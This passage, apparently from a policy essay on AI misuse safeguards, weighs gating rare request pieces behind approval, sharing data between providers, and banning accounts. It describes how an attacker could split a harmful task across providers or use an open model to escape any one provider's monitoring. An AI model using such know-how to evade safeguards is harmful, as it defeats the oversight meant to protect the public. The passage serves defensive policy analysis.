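A developer can stop an attack without checking every user, because the attack fails if the attacker lacks even one necessary piece. The developer could allow most requests and require permission only for the piece that the fewest honest users need. In the example above, that would be A, which harmless users requested only 10 times. If those users worked at a few recognized laboratories, the developer could approve them in advance and refuse everyone else while turning away few honest users.

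Anthropic already varies access in a similar way. Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biology can apply to use its Mythos models. An approval process can also establish whether the user is entitled to do the work.

This approach works less well when every piece is in common use. Many of the steps in a cyberattack are also routine tasks for programmers and system administrators, so restricting any of them would affect many honest people. Approval also tends to favour established institutions over independent researchers, small companies and people in countries where the developer cannot check credentials. And approved users can misuse their access or lose control of their accounts, so the developer still needs to monitor what they do.

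### Sharing information between providers

If an attacker split a harmful request into questions and sent each to a different provider, even a company that could link all of its own accounts would have only part of the record. Each provider's part would look innocent.

Providers could share what they know, but the most useful information is also the most sensitive. To detect a split task before it is complete, they would need to compare ordinary requests from people who have done nothing wrong, and to match accounts at different companies that belong to the same person. A central record of these requests and accounts would expose far more than any one company's data. It would also give a few large companies detailed information about their competitors' customers.

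A more limited arrangement would have providers share only confirmed cases, such as the identifiers of accounts they had already banned for serious misuse. This would make it harder for attackers to move to another company after being caught, with much less harm to privacy. It would not help with an attacker whom no provider had noticed, and someone banned by mistake could lose access to several services at once, so users would need a way to appeal. Neither arrangement would cover pieces that an attacker obtained from an open model on a private computer, since no provider has a record of those requests.
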